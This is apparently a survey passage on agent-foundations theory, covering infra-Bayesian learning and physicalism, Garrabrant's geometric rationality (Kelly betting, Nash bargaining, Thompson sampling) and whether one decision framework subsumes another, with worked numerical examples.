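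The work on ambiguous online learning doesn't use probabilities. Each hypothesis only lists the outcomes that are possible in each situation. In classical online learning, the worst-case number of mistakes is either bounded or grows in proportion to time. In the ambiguous setting, Kosoy found a third possibility, growth as the square root of time, which arises because some mistakes are invisible. Suppose one of many cloud patterns always brings frost, while the others may or may not. A forecaster who predicts "frost or no frost" under the first pattern has made a mistake, because the true rule allows only frost, but no observation will reveal the mistake.

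Over 10,000 nights, the forecaster could wait until a pattern has brought frost 100 times without exception, and then predict frost alone. The special pattern leads to at most 100 mistakes. Each of the other patterns can cause only one mistake, and only after 100 nights, so together they add at most another 100. Kosoy also proved an exact correspondence with apple tasting, an older problem in which the learner finds out whether an apple is good only by biting into it. The results assume that one of the hypotheses is true, although it may be incomplete. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) uses hypotheses of this kind to predict sequences of symbols, in a setting borrowed from work by Joshi and colleagues on bandits.

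### Physicalism and the monotonicity problem

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy introduced in 2021, applies credal sets to the question of what a universe contains. An agent can be uncertain about mathematics as well as physics, so each hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical world and the outputs of programs. These joint beliefs make it possible to define when a universe runs a program. Roughly, it does so if the physical facts would have been different had the program's output been different. The agenda's alignment protocol needs this criterion to find the user.

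For example, a calculator that displays 56 is running the multiplication of 7 by 8, because it would have displayed something else if the product were different. A stone that happens to have 56 scratches is not running it, because the stone would have the same scratches whatever the product was. The product can't actually be different, but supposing that it is makes sense for an agent that has not yet worked out the answer.

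The criterion can establish that a program must be running, but it can never rule out that more programs are running than the physical facts require. Combined with the worst-case rule, this restricts which values can affect an agent's choices. Suppose an agent assigns −10 to a simulation of someone in pain and could switch it off at a loss of 1. In the worst case, the program is running whatever the agent does, so acting leads to −11 and not acting leads to −10. The agent never acts, and its dislike of the program has no effect on its choices. Under this restriction, called the monotonicity principle, only values for which running more programs is never worse make a difference.

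LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* index includes a 2023 post by David Matolcsi, which says that the principle follows naturally from infra-Bayesianism and is a problem. The index also includes a 2025 post by Marcus Ogren on a non-monotonic version of physicalism.

### Objections and replies

An agent that plans for the worst case can lose a lot of reward when the world is benign. Aryal and colleagues measured this loss in a bandit with two arms, one of which gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the arm with the higher probability also occasionally gave a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had Knightian uncertainty about whether its world was risky. When 99 percent of worlds were risky, its median regret was 9.6, the same as for a Bayesian who knew that percentage, while a Bayesian who thought that only 1 percent were risky had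 a median regret of 610. When 99 percent of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a well-informed Bayesian. The arms' expected rewards differ by 0.4 per pull in a safe world, so a regret of 39.6 equals choosing the worse arm 99 times.

Appel and Kosoy have a partial reply. The agent is pessimistic only about what a hypothesis leaves open, and several hypotheses can be true at once. A learner with low regret for every hypothesis will eventually get about as much reward as the most favorable true hypothesis guarantees. If "this arm gives an average reward of at least 0.7" is true and is one of the learner's hypotheses, the learner ends up with about 0.7 per round. But it has to pull the arm to learn this, which the cautious agent in the experiment avoided doing. Kosoy also found that hypotheses that only set a minimum for the expected reward often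 have poor regret bounds.

It is also debatable whether non-realizability causes much trouble in practice. Forecasters and engineers often do well with models they know to be false. Kosoy and Pathak acknowledge that existing algorithms for adversarial bandits already solve the robust problem when the number of arms is small. The experiments by Aryal and colleagues don't settle the matter, because the Bayesian agent that did badly had the true kind of world among its hypotheses but gave it too low a probability. In another of their tests, the Bayesian agents did worse because each was certain of one extreme case, and they concede that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would have chosen the same arm as the infra-Bayesian.

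The case for infra-Bayesianism is stronger when others adapt to the agent. Appel and Kosoy give the example of an AI system that manages investments while other traders study its past behavior and try to profit from it. A model that was accurate on average in the past may fail in exactly the cases the traders can exploit.

The theory is also far from the neural networks that AI developers train. Aryal and colleagues' agent handles only finite sets of outcomes and small sets of hypotheses, and they list large hypothesis classes and function approximation, which includes neural networks, as open problems. The hardness results suggest that a practical approximation will need to exploit some further structure in the world, even if the ideal has to come first, as Soares and Fallenstein argued with chess. Structure that makes planning easy isn't enough, since Kosoy and Pathak found a case where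 planning is easy and learning is still hard.

An infra-Bayesian counterpart of AIXI would need a way to measure how simple an incomplete hypothesis is. *Infra-Bayesian Logic* (2023) tried to build a formal language in which the length of a description would determine a hypothesis's weight. "And" would correspond to the intersection of two belief sets, and "or" to the smallest convex set that contains both. The attempt failed for the full language, which also has statements about statements, because operations such as "and" are not always continuous. For example, the belief that tonight's low will be exactly 0 degrees contradicts the belief that it will be exactly 0.001 degrees. The two beliefs contradict each other however small the difference between the temperatures is, but agree when the difference is zero.

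A weaker version of the logic, limited to finite sets and without statements about statements, does work and can describe many simple environments. The post also suggests replacing the logic with programs that can consult an unspecified source of answers. Each program would stand for all the environments that different answers could produce. The post leaves open whether the full language failed because of a technical nuisance or a deeper problem.

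## Geometric rationality

An infra-Bayesian agent can prefer a coin toss between two tickets to either ticket, because it doesn't rely on any single probability. Scott Garrabrant arrived at a similar preference by keeping ordinary probabilities and changing how an agent averages over them. *Geometric Rationality* (Garrabrant, 2022) gives that name to a cluster of techniques that tend to maximize the geometric expectation of natural features of the world or the self, such as wealth.

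The geometric expectation is the probability-weighted geometric mean. If a quantity f takes the value f(x) with probability P(x), then

G[f] = ∏ f(x)^P(x) = exp(E[ln f])

For an even chance of $50 or $200, the ordinary expectation is $125 and the geometric expectation is √(50 × 200), or $100. The geometric expectation of a quantity is the exponential of its expected logarithm, and the exponential function is increasing, so whatever maximizes one also maximizes the other. Garrabrant noticed that several well-known methods maximize an expected logarithm, and argues in *The Geometric Expectation* that this pattern looks complicated only because people are used to adding. The geometric expectation of wealth is in dollars, while its expected logarithm is in log dollars, a unit with no intuitive meaning.

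Garrabrant had been holding the posts back to develop a firmer theory, but published them in November and December 2022, after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had said he would accept a 49 percent risk of destroying the Earth for a 51 percent chance of creating a second one. The posts were mainly for effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as possible, and gave them reasons not to stake everything on one calculation. Garrabrant did not offer the idea as a foundation for AI alignment. In the last post, *Local Memes Against Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant admits that the posts don't add up to a complete framework. They contain objections to the standard theory and suggestions about where a better one might lie.

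### Kelly betting

Most of Garrabrant's examples rely on one result from calculus. Suppose an agent divides one unit of something into shares p₁, p₂, … for claimants whose weights w₁, w₂, … add up to 1. The weighted sum w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … is largest when the claimant with the most weight gets everything. The weighted product p₁^w₁ · p₂^w₂ · … is largest when each claimant's share equals its weight. Garrabrant calls this allocation proportional representation.

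The Kelly criterion, named after the engineer John Kelly, is a rule for sizing bets. Suppose a gambler can bet at even odds on a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time, and stakes a fraction f of their wealth on heads. Their wealth is multiplied by 1 + f with probability 0.6 and by 1 − f with probability 0.4, so the geometric expectation of the multiplier is

(1 + f)^0.6 · (1 − f)^0.4

Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), so f = 0.2. The gambler should stake 20 percent of their wealth, which then grows by a factor of about 1.02 per round. After 100 rounds with 60 wins, they have about 7.5 times their starting wealth. If they stake 40 percent, their wealth slowly shrinks in the long run, even though every bet is in their favor.

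Staking everything maximizes expected wealth, which grows by 20 percent per round. After ten rounds, a gambler who started with $100 has $619 on average. But this average comes from a 0.6 percent chance of $102,400 and a 99.4 percent chance of nothing.

The usual argument for the Kelly criterion is that, in the long run, a Kelly bettor ends up with more money than someone who follows any essentially different rule, with probability approaching 1. In *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority*, Garrabrant gives an argument that applies even to a single bet. Suppose a gambler with $100 can bet at even odds on a coin that has a 60% chance of landing heads. Before the toss, the gambler has two possible future selves, one who will see heads and one who will see tails. If each owns a share of the money equal to its probability, the first bets $60 on heads and the second bets $40 on tails. These bets partly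 cancel, leaving $20 on heads, which is the Kelly bet.

If the bookmaker pays only 95 cents per dollar staked, betting on both sides is wasteful. The first self would end up with $117 if the coin landed heads, and the second with $78 if it landed tails. The Kelly bet, about $17.89 on heads alone, also leaves $117 after heads but leaves $82.11 after tails.

At fair odds, the Kelly bets of two gamblers also add up to the Kelly bet of one gambler who has their combined money and weights their views by their wealth. Suppose two gamblers have $100 each, and one thinks heads has a 60 percent chance while the other thinks tails has a 90 percent chance. They bet $20 on heads and $80 on tails, a net $60 on tails. A third gambler, who has $200 and thinks the other two are equally likely to be right, gives tails a 65 percent chance and also bets $60 on it. If the coin lands heads, the first two have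 $120 and $20 left, and their next bets come to a net $8 on heads. The third gambler updates by Bayes' rule, which shifts probability between the two views in the same proportions as the bets shifted money between the first two gamblers. The third gambler now favors the first gambler's view by 6 to 1 and also bets $8 on heads.

### People, hypotheses and beliefs

Nash bargaining, which John Nash introduced in 1950, applies the same operation across people. Each person's utility is zero for what they would get without an agreement, and the group picks the option with the highest product of expected utilities. This also maximizes the geometric mean, and unequal exponents can give people unequal weights. For example, if two people value money in proportion to its amount and get nothing unless they agree, they split $100 equally.

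The method doesn't require comparing one person's utility with another's, since doubling one person's numbers doubles every product and leaves the ranking of options unchanged. A utilitarian who maximizes the total and an egalitarian who maximizes the smallest share both need such comparisons. Garrabrant proved that if everyone can gain at once, and utilities are scaled so that everyone gets exactly 1 from the Nash bargain, then the utilitarian, the egalitarian and the Nash bargainer can all choose the same option. Economists had already studied this compromise. Rachmilevitch (2014), in *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian*, proved formal versions of the claim in the title.

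Thompson sampling is a trial-and-error learning method in which the learner draws each hypothesis with its current probability and takes the action that is best under the hypothesis drawn. If the left arm of a bandit is best under hypotheses with a total probability of 70 percent, the learner pulls it 70 percent of the time. In *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation*, Garrabrant shows that this maximizes the geometric expectation, over hypotheses, of the probability of choosing the best action. To maximize the arithmetic expectation, the learner would always pull the left arm.

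To show why this matters, Garrabrant gives the example of a hypothesis that is right about everything, except that it predicts wolves will eat anyone who takes a certain action. A learner that gives this hypothesis enough weight and maximizes expected reward never takes the action, so it never learns that there are no wolves. Occasional random experiments may not help. If the hypothesis predicts wolves only on days that are powers of 2, a learner that experiments with probability 1/t on day t will experiment on only about two of those days, however long it runs. A Thompson sampler keeps trying the action until the evidence has nearly eliminated the hypothesis, and then almost stops experimenting.

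This guarantee assumes that the true hypothesis has a positive probability and that the learner gets good feedback on its goal. It also doesn't help where mistakes are permanent. If there really are wolves, exploring will get a Thompson sampler killed.

Garrabrant lists Bayesian updating only as "arguably" a case. Suppose a grower gives frost a probability of 0.2, fog 0.3 and a clear night 0.5. Without new evidence, the grower's existing beliefs maximize the geometric expectation of the probability assigned to the true weather. If the grower learns that the night is not clear, any beliefs consistent with this give a clear night probability zero. The geometric expectation then contains a factor of 0^0.5 and is zero for all such beliefs, so maximizing it cannot select among them.

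Garrabrant avoids this problem by requiring the probability of frost or fog to be at least b and letting b approach 1. The result is 0.4 for frost and 0.6 for fog, which matches Bayes' rule. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, a December 2025 post on LessWrong, works through the general derivation. The derivation is longer than Bayes' rule, which probably explains the "arguably". Garrabrant thinks the longer method is worthwhile when someone learns a fact that Bayes' rule doesn't cover, such as that two variables are independent.

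### When to multiply and when to add

These methods also use ordinary averages. In Nash bargaining, each person's expected utility is an arithmetic average over what might happen to them, and only the average across people is geometric. A Thompson sampler finds the best action under each hypothesis by its expected reward, and averages geometrically only across hypotheses. Garrabrant calls the dividing line the AM-GM boundary, after the arithmetic and geometric means:

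G across clusters [ E within each cluster [ value ] ]

A large enough gain for one part of a cluster can make up for any loss to another part of it, but no gain to other clusters can make up for leaving one cluster with zero.

If everything is in one cluster, the formula is ordinary expected utility, which allows utility monsters, people who get so much utility from resources that maximizing the total means giving them nearly everything. If the clusters are too small, an agent may take actions in proportion to their utilities and never really maximize anything.

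The choice of clusters determines most of what the theory recommends. Garrabrant thinks the right choice depends on the context, and offers only a language for discussing it. For example, when a coin toss decides which of two people gets a prize, Nash bargaining averages over the toss arithmetically, within each person. But when a toss decides how much money a gambler has, Garrabrant's argument for Kelly betting treats the gambler in heads and the gambler in tails as separate selves and averages over them geometrically. If the two selves were one cluster, then under the same formula the gambler should stake everything.

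In *Geometric Averaging in Consequentialist Ethics*, Harwood gives a firmer rule for choosing between geometric and arithmetic averages in gambles with money, based on how the gamble repeats. Suppose a coin toss raises a person's wealth by 50 percent or lowers it by 40 percent. Someone with $100 has $105 on average after one toss. If they keep betting all their wealth, each win and loss together multiply it by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so they lose about 5 percent per toss in the long run. But if many people with $100 each take the gamble once and share the results equally, everyone ends up with about $105. The geometric average is therefore a better guide when gains and losses compound, and the arithmetic average is better when the stakes stay fixed or people pool their results.

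Maximizing either average also leads to nearly the same choices when an agent controls only a small part of a total. A donor who adds $1,000 to a billion-dollar fund changes its logarithm almost in proportion to the donation, so the donor can maximize expected dollars. Garrabrant warns that this reasoning fails if many donors think alike, because together they control much more of the fund.

### A strict preference for a coin toss

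Suppose Alice and Bob have to choose a holiday together, and they rank their options by the geometric mean of their expected utilities.

| Option | Alice | Bob | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Mountains | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| A coin toss between them | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The couple is indifferent between the beach and the mountains but strictly prefers the coin toss. Like the parent with one sweet and two children, the couple therefore violates the independence axiom. An expected utility maximizer never prefers a gamble to every one of its possible outcomes.

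Garrabrant defines geometrically rational preferences in the same way. There must be a probability distribution over utility functions such that the agent ranks gambles by

G over utility functions [ E over outcomes [ U ] ]

With only one utility function, this is ordinary expected utility.

### Atlanta, Boston and California

Garrabrant's defense of violating independence is also about a married couple. Alice would rather move to Atlanta and Bob would rather move to Boston. Bob also has an 80 percent chance of a job in California, and the couple will go there if he gets it. The story has no numbers, but these utilities fit it:

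| Option | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Boston | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| California | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.4 | 8.2 | 19.7 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.8 | 17.6 |

If the only choice is between Atlanta and Boston, the couple picks Boston. If a job is likely to take them to California instead, they plan on Atlanta in case the job falls through, because Bob already does so well in expectation that the fallback should favor Alice.

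A trader might try to exploit this. After the job falls through, the trader offers to let Alice and Bob switch from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. A couple that compared the two cities afresh would pay, and would have been better off choosing Boston from the start. Garrabrant replies that Alice and Bob don't want to switch. They are updateless, meaning they keep to the policy that was best before they learned the outcome, and they still count the possible worlds in which Bob got his job. The offset in infra-Bayesianism protects an agent's plan in a similar way.

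This blocks the trade, but the couple's preferences now depend on things that didn't happen. In a variant of the story, the offer is withdrawn before they discuss Atlanta and Boston. They then have to work out what they would have agreed to if they had thought about it earlier. It isn't clear how far back they should go, since either of them may have been lucky or unlucky long before they met.

Garrabrant also argues that the independence axiom was always less well justified than people thought. The standard defense of utility functions assumes that an agent's preferences respect Bayesian updating. In the counterfactual mugging thought experiment, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that updates on seeing tails refuses to pay, but before the toss it would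 have wanted to be an agent that pays. Garrabrant concludes that stable preferences can't always respect updating, so having a utility function is permissible but not required. However, counterfactual mugging by itself only supports choosing whole policies, which an agent can do while still maximizing expected utility.

Another reader proposed treating "Atlanta after losing the job" and "Atlanta when there was never a job" as different outcomes, so that an ordinary utility function could fit the couple's choices. This works, but if people can always redescribe outcomes this way, the independence axiom rules out very little. A different reader argued that the couple has a decision procedure rather than preferences, and that by a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, only a weighted sum of individual utilities can count as a rational group's preferences. Garrabrant asked why Bob should count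 as having preferences if the couple doesn't. This is a fair question for anyone who thinks that people consist of subagents, as Wentworth once proposed, but it doesn't show that Bob's own preferences violate independence.

The same critic pointed out that Alice and Bob could both do better with an insurance contract, in which Bob compensates Alice if they end up in Boston. Garrabrant agreed that they should maximize the sum of their utilities if they can transfer utility freely at a fixed rate, but said the example assumes they can't.

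### Where is zero?

The geometric mean depends on where zero is. Adding 10 to all of Alice's holiday utilities doesn't change her preferences, because the zero point of a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function is arbitrary. But the beach is now worth 19 to Alice and 1 to Bob, and the mountains are worth 11 and 9. The geometric means are 4.4 for the beach, 9.9 for the mountains and 8.7 for the coin toss, so the couple now goes to the mountains instead of tossing a coin.

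Money has a natural zero, but people can still measure from the wrong one. A commenter on *The Geometric Expectation* considered a fair coin toss that pays either one cent or $100. The geometric mean of the prizes is $1, which would be an absurdly low price for the toss. For someone who already has $1,000, the geometric mean of their total wealth after the toss is $1,048.81, so the toss is worth almost $49 to them. Another commenter concluded that people should maximize their bank account, not the addition to it.

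In Nash bargaining, each person's zero point is what they would get if the talks failed. This is fairly clear for two people who would go their separate ways. With three people, two might form an alliance without the third, so what each would get without a full agreement depends on which alliances they expect. Garrabrant admits in the last post of the sequence that he hasn't explained where the zero points come from.

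*Should we maximize the geometric expectation of utility* (2024) points out that any gamble with some chance of zero utility has a geometric expectation of zero, however small the chance and however large the other prizes. An agent that follows this rule violates the continuity axiom, and if it thinks every option carries some chance of zero utility, it can't rank any of them. The post suggests minimizing the chance of zero and using the geometric mean only to break ties. Its author had hoped to find a replacement for expected utility, but concluded that geometric averaging mostly moves the problems around.

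### One formula, several reasons

Maximizing the geometric expectation of wealth is the same as maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth. A Kelly bettor is therefore an ordinary expected utility maximizer with log utility, and satisfies the independence axiom. Garrabrant accepted this in reply to a commenter, and said the formal definition is more about Nash bargaining.

*Expected Utility, Geometric Utility, and Other Equivalent Representations* (StrivingForLegibility, 2024) proved a more general result. An agent that maximizes the geometric mean of some positive quantity has the same preferences as one that maximizes the arithmetic mean of that quantity's logarithm. The harmonic mean and a large family of other averages also have arithmetic equivalents. None of them can represent a strict preference for a coin toss. Such a preference requires two different averages, one inside the other,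 as in Garrabrant's definition. Nash bargaining therefore requires giving up independence but Kelly betting does not, so the theory doesn't derive both from that one change.

The methods may share less than they seem to, since the reasons for using them differ. Long-run growth is a good reason to use the Kelly criterion, but not for two people to split a prize equally. Nash derived the bargaining solution from conditions on fair agreements, such as the requirement that no other option is better for everyone. The usual case for Thompson sampling is that it explores well. The methods also maximize different things: money, utility and the probability of choosing the best action.

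Garrabrant gives two explanations for the pattern. The first is that the methods are connected, since the argument about future selves derives Kelly betting from Nash bargaining, and Kelly bettors reproduce Bayesian updating. The second is that the geometric expectation is simple enough that it should appear often. The second explanation weakens the case for a unified theory, because a simple formula can appear in many places for unrelated reasons, as the arithmetic mean does. The first is stronger, and proportional representation is a real mathematical link. But using it requires deciding beforehand that the claimants deserve shares in proportion to their weights, and the reason for that may differ from case to case.

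Garrabrant also suggests that evolution is a common cause. If Kelly bettors eventually own everything, natural selection might have favored similar instincts, which would explain why people tend to avoid risk. Garrabrant acknowledges not having looked deeply into the data.

### Extensions

Other writers have mostly developed the part of geometric rationality about groups. Wei Dai had noticed years earlier that two AI systems might be unable to merge into one expected utility maximizer. Suppose one wants to turn at least 60 percent of the universe into paperclips and the other wants to do the same with staples. A merged system that maximized a weighted sum of their goals would pursue only the more promising one, so the other system would refuse to merge. One reader replied that they could toss a coin first and then build a system with the winner's goal. This gives both a fair chance, but they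 have to agree to the toss before a single maximizer exists.

In *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!*, Demski responded to an informal conjecture by Garrabrant with an argument based on a theorem by Andrew Critch. The theorem concerns parties with different beliefs who share control of one agent. If their agreement is efficient, influence shifts toward the parties whose predictions come true, much as money moved between the two gamblers.

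StrivingForLegibility has developed the idea into geometric utilitarianism, which judges a group's options by a weighted geometric mean of its members' utilities. Every efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can gain without someone else losing, maximizes such a mean for some choice of weights. Since weights can be chosen to fit any efficient outcome afterwards, the framework predicts nothing unless someone specifies them in advance. Its advantage over weighted sums is that it allows compromise. If two people value money in proportion to its amount, a weighted sum either gives all of it to one of them or is indifferent between all divisions, while the geometric mean divides it according to their weights.

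*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* identifies a problem with ignoring the scale of people's utilities. If Bob values a set of tokens much more than Alice does, Nash bargaining over the tokens alone still gives each of them a share. Both would be better off if Bob took all the tokens and paid Alice.

*Unpacking Geometric Rationality* tries to build a complete agent from these parts. It starts with expected utility maximizers, combines them by weighted Nash bargaining, and derives Thompson sampling and the $20 bet from the result. It also tries to do without expected utility maximizers by starting from simple counts of things in the world. For instance, a temperature regulator could consist of two parts that bargain, one scoring each temperature T as T and the other scoring it as 197.2 − T. The product of the two scores is highest at 98.6 degrees Fahrenheit, normal human body temperature.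 Outside the range from 0 to 197.2, one score is negative and the bargain breaks down.

The same post shows that groups of groups don't combine as neatly as the gamblers did. Suppose two teams choose between two plans, and each team scores a plan by the product of its members' gains. The first plan gives the teams scores of 4 and 9, and the second gives them 6 and 5. If all the members bargain together, they choose the first plan, because 36 is more than 30. But if the teams bargain as units, each team's gain is its score minus what it could score on its own. If the first team could score 3 alone and the second could score 0, their gains are 1 and 9 under the first plan and 3 and 5 under the second, so they choose the second plan, because 15 is more than 9. The outcome therefore depends on who formed a team before the bargaining began, and Garrabrant had hoped to avoid this kind of dependence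 on boundaries.

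## Claims that one framework contains the others

Geometric rationality applies one formula to bets, bargains and beliefs. The other frameworks have also led to subsumption claims, claims that one framework contains another as a special case, a part or a consequence. If the strongest of these claims were true, a single theory of agents would already exist in outline. Most of these claims are weaker in their original wording than in summaries.

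### Translation, special case and explanation

In the weakest sense, one framework contains another if people can translate the other's statements into its notation. For example, Wentworth lists a result in *Some existing selection theorems* that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to minimizing expected description length. The two problems have the same solution if one picks a code in which an outcome's description gets one bit shorter for every extra unit of utility. This lets people apply information theory to goals, but it doesn't help them predict what any particular agent will do.

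A newer theory contains an older one as a special case if adding a condition to the newer theory yields the older one. Infra-Bayesianism contains ordinary Bayesian decision theory in this sense, because an agent whose credal set has only one member makes the same choices as a Bayesian.

Explaining a law requires more than showing that it is a special case of a more general one. Boyle's law, that halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure, is a special case of the general gas law. The kinetic theory explains it, because in half the volume the molecules hit each part of the walls twice as often. The kinetic theory also predicts that the law will fail in a very dense gas, where the molecules take up much of the space.

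### The claims and their strength

Wentworth's list of selection theorems includes the coherence theorems and the Kelly criterion. The coherence theorems fit only with the added assumption that selection penalizes dominated strategies, so listing them is close to relabeling. The Kelly criterion is a real special case. Kelly bettors achieve the highest growth rate in a long series of independent bets, so the criterion predicts which gamblers will end up with the money, as a selection theorem should. Wentworth points out that this doesn't give anyone a philosophical reason to bet this way.

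Wentworth makes a weaker claim about logical induction, writing only that it "can be viewed as" a selection theorem and leaving it off the list. Logical induction is a method, which Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. They built it as a market in which simple programs bet on the statements. In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth mentions having proved that every logical inductor behaves like a market. This result has the form of a selection theorem, since it derives a type signature from a standard of performance, but it involves no process of selection.

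Kosoy's claim about selection theorems is weaker still. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she mentions Wentworth's program in parentheses, as "related" to her problem of describing non-ideal agents. To contain selection theorems, the agenda would have to predict which agents form, but so far its agency measure only scores existing policies.

She makes a much stronger claim about decision rules, that quantilization and Nash bargaining are both special cases of infra-Bayesianism. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* supplies much of the mathematics. An infra-Bayesian agent normally has one utility function and a set of probability distributions. The post reverses this, giving the agent a set of utility functions and having it judge each plan by the lowest expected utility any of them gives it.

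Suppose an agent has 100 possible actions, all equally likely under a trusted reference policy, and believes that its utility function is wrong by at most 0.1 per action on average. The total error could be as high as 10 and fall entirely on one action, so the agent could lose 10 by taking the apparently best action. If it picks at random from the apparently best ten, it loses at most 1 on average. How many actions it should include depends on how quickly their apparent utility falls off, but the best plan is always some form of quantilization. This comes close to explaining a quantilizer's caution, because it identifies the beliefs under which that caution makes sense.

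Nash bargaining fits for a less obvious reason. The geometric mean of two positive numbers a and b is the lowest value that (ta + b/t)/2 takes for any positive t. In the holiday example, the beach was worth 9 to Alice and 1 to Bob. At t = 1/3 the formula gives 3, their geometric mean, and every other positive t gives more. Each t sets a fixed rate for trading Alice's utility against Bob's. By maximizing the geometric mean, the couple therefore acts as if an adversary could see their plan and then choose the exchange rate that gives it the lowest value.

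In a comment on the post, Garrabrant agreed that both lines of research had reached the same mathematical object, but interpreted it as a "capacity for compromise". Garrabrant also noted an advantage over ordinary Nash bargaining, which only picks out the best option: the merged object ranks every gamble, so it can be used in a further bargain. Infra-Bayesianism contains the bargaining rule as a special case, but that doesn't explain why anyone would use the rule, since people can want a fair holiday without fearing an adversary.

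Everitt, Hammond and colleagues in the Causal Incentives Working Group want to build a formal theory of safe AI on causal foundations. They argue that agency, intention, harm, deception and fairness all build on causality. For instance, a goal-directed system is one whose goals cause its behavior. Most of this restates existing concepts in causal terms, which can expose ambiguities when done carefully, as the diagrams of safety proposals did. The exception is their claim that agents with a causal model generalize much more easily to changed environments, because Richens and Everitt later proved a similar theorem. The group is modest about the larger goal, calling a theory of agency "one hope" for the research and expecting it to complement agent foundations.

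Garrabrant makes a bolder claim in *The Geometric Expectation*. After listing Nash bargaining, Kelly betting and the log scoring rule, he writes that "to a certain extent, there is really only one instance of this pattern". The log scoring rule grades forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster who believes heads has a 60 percent chance does best by reporting 60 percent. The geometric expectation of the probability given to the actual outcome is 0.51 for that report, compared with 0.37 for a report of 90 percent.

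The Kelly bettor's growth factor per round on the same coin is 1.02, which is twice 0.51. A gambler who divides all their money between heads and tails at even odds ends up with twice the amount they bet on the winning side. Good forecasting and good betting are therefore the same problem here, which explains why one formula works for both. The link to bargaining is looser, because it depends on treating possible future selves as people with claims to the money. A commenter called the idea identical to ergodicity economics, which Ole Peters and Alex Adamou have developed since about 2011. That is plausible for wealth that compounds, but less so for dividing a prize once.

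Wentworth's other research program, on natural abstraction, involves a different kind of claim. According to *Natural Abstractions*, a review by outsiders, its central hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. An abstraction is a summary that discards information but still supports reliable predictions, as temperature and pressure do for a gas. *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* translates Demski and Garrabrant's core problems into problems about abstraction. The 2025 update of *The Plan* describes natural abstraction as a bottleneck for understanding embedded agents and interpreting neural networks. Research on both may therefore depend on understanding natural abstraction, but its results wouldn't follow from that understanding.

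In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth keeps abstraction separate from selection theorems. Abstraction is about the structure of the world, while selection theorems are about the structure of systems that survive selection. Because the two are separate, it is a substantive claim that selection favors systems whose internal organization reflects the world's natural abstractions. Proving this would explain why different agents have similar world models. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a narrower result. It gives conditions under which an agent can be sure of expressing its concepts in terms of another agent's, provided that the two make the same predictions. If these conditions hold widely, they might help with choosing the variables in causal influence diagrams, a problem those diagrams leave open.

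Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which agents act to reduce expected surprise. Some of its advocates claim that it contains expected utility theory. In *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, Noé Kuhn (2025) found that the two are equivalent in Markov decision processes only if there is a limit on how much the expected utility maximizer can deliberate, and that they differ slightly when states are hidden.

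### One coin and several frameworks

Suppose a gambler with $100 can bet at even odds on each of ten coin tosses. The coin lands on one side 60 percent of the time, and the gambler thinks that side is equally likely to be heads or tails. Before the first toss, someone offers to sell the gambler the knowledge of which side it is. The table gives the highest price worth paying, for ten tosses and for shorter and longer games.

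| What the gambler maximizes | One toss | Ten tosses | A hundred tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected wealth | $16.67 | $49.13 | $50.00 |
| Geometric expectation of wealth | $1.99 | $15.72 | $47.04 |
| Worst-case expected wealth, if the coin might also be fair | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The prices never exceed $50 because the gambler can always split the money, using $50 to bet as if the coin favors heads and $50 to bet as if it favors tails. The half that was bet on the right assumption does half as well as an informed gambler's $100.

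The first two rows differ so much at ten tosses because the gamblers use the information differently. An informed gambler who stakes everything on every toss ends up with $619 on average, while the geometric expectation of an informed Kelly bettor's wealth rises only to about $122.

Kuhn shows that an expected utility maximizer would look at a free cue that reveals which arm of a maze holds a reward, contrary to what some proponents of active inference have claimed. If a right guess scores 1 and a wrong one scores -1, guessing scores 0 on average, while looking first scores 1.

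An analyst can use a causal influence diagram to check whether the information could have any value. The coin's bias affects both the seller's message and the tosses, and the tosses affect the gambler's wealth, so the message meets the graphical criterion for value of information. The diagram also rules out any incentive to influence the coin, since no arrow leads from the bets to the tosses. But the same arrows fit all three rows of the table, so they don't determine a price or a stake.

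Someone looking for a selection theorem would ask which gamblers end up with most of the money. In a long enough game, the Kelly bettors do, including those who have to learn the bias from the tosses. But the theorem is about the long-run growth rate, which a single payment doesn't change. A Kelly bettor who pays $90 for information about the bias has the same growth rate as one who pays nothing, so the theorem doesn't limit the price.

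A learning theorist would compare the gambler with someone who already knows the bias. A gambler who uses the two accounts always has at least half as much money as an informed Kelly bettor, so the gambler's regret in log wealth is at most ln 2, or about 0.69, however long the game lasts. The average regret per toss shrinks to zero, so the gambler learns without buying the information. But we can't use this comparison to decide whether the information is worth $15 in a short game. A gambler who stakes everything can also go broke, which is a trap in Kosoy's sense.

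The last row of the table depends heavily on which coins are possible. Information about the coin's bias is worthless if the coin is fair, so a gambler who plans only for the worst case won't pay for it when a fair coin is possible. If this gambler could rule out a fair coin, they would pay up to $49.13 for ten tosses. For a Bayesian who maximizes expected wealth, giving the fair coin a 10 percent probability lowers the maximum price only to $48.27. An infra-Bayesian could avoid valuing the tosses at zero by treating the three coins as separate hypotheses, each with its own probability, and applying the worst-case rule only to what each hypothesis leaves open. The worst-case rule doesn't determine how to divide the possibilities into hypotheses.

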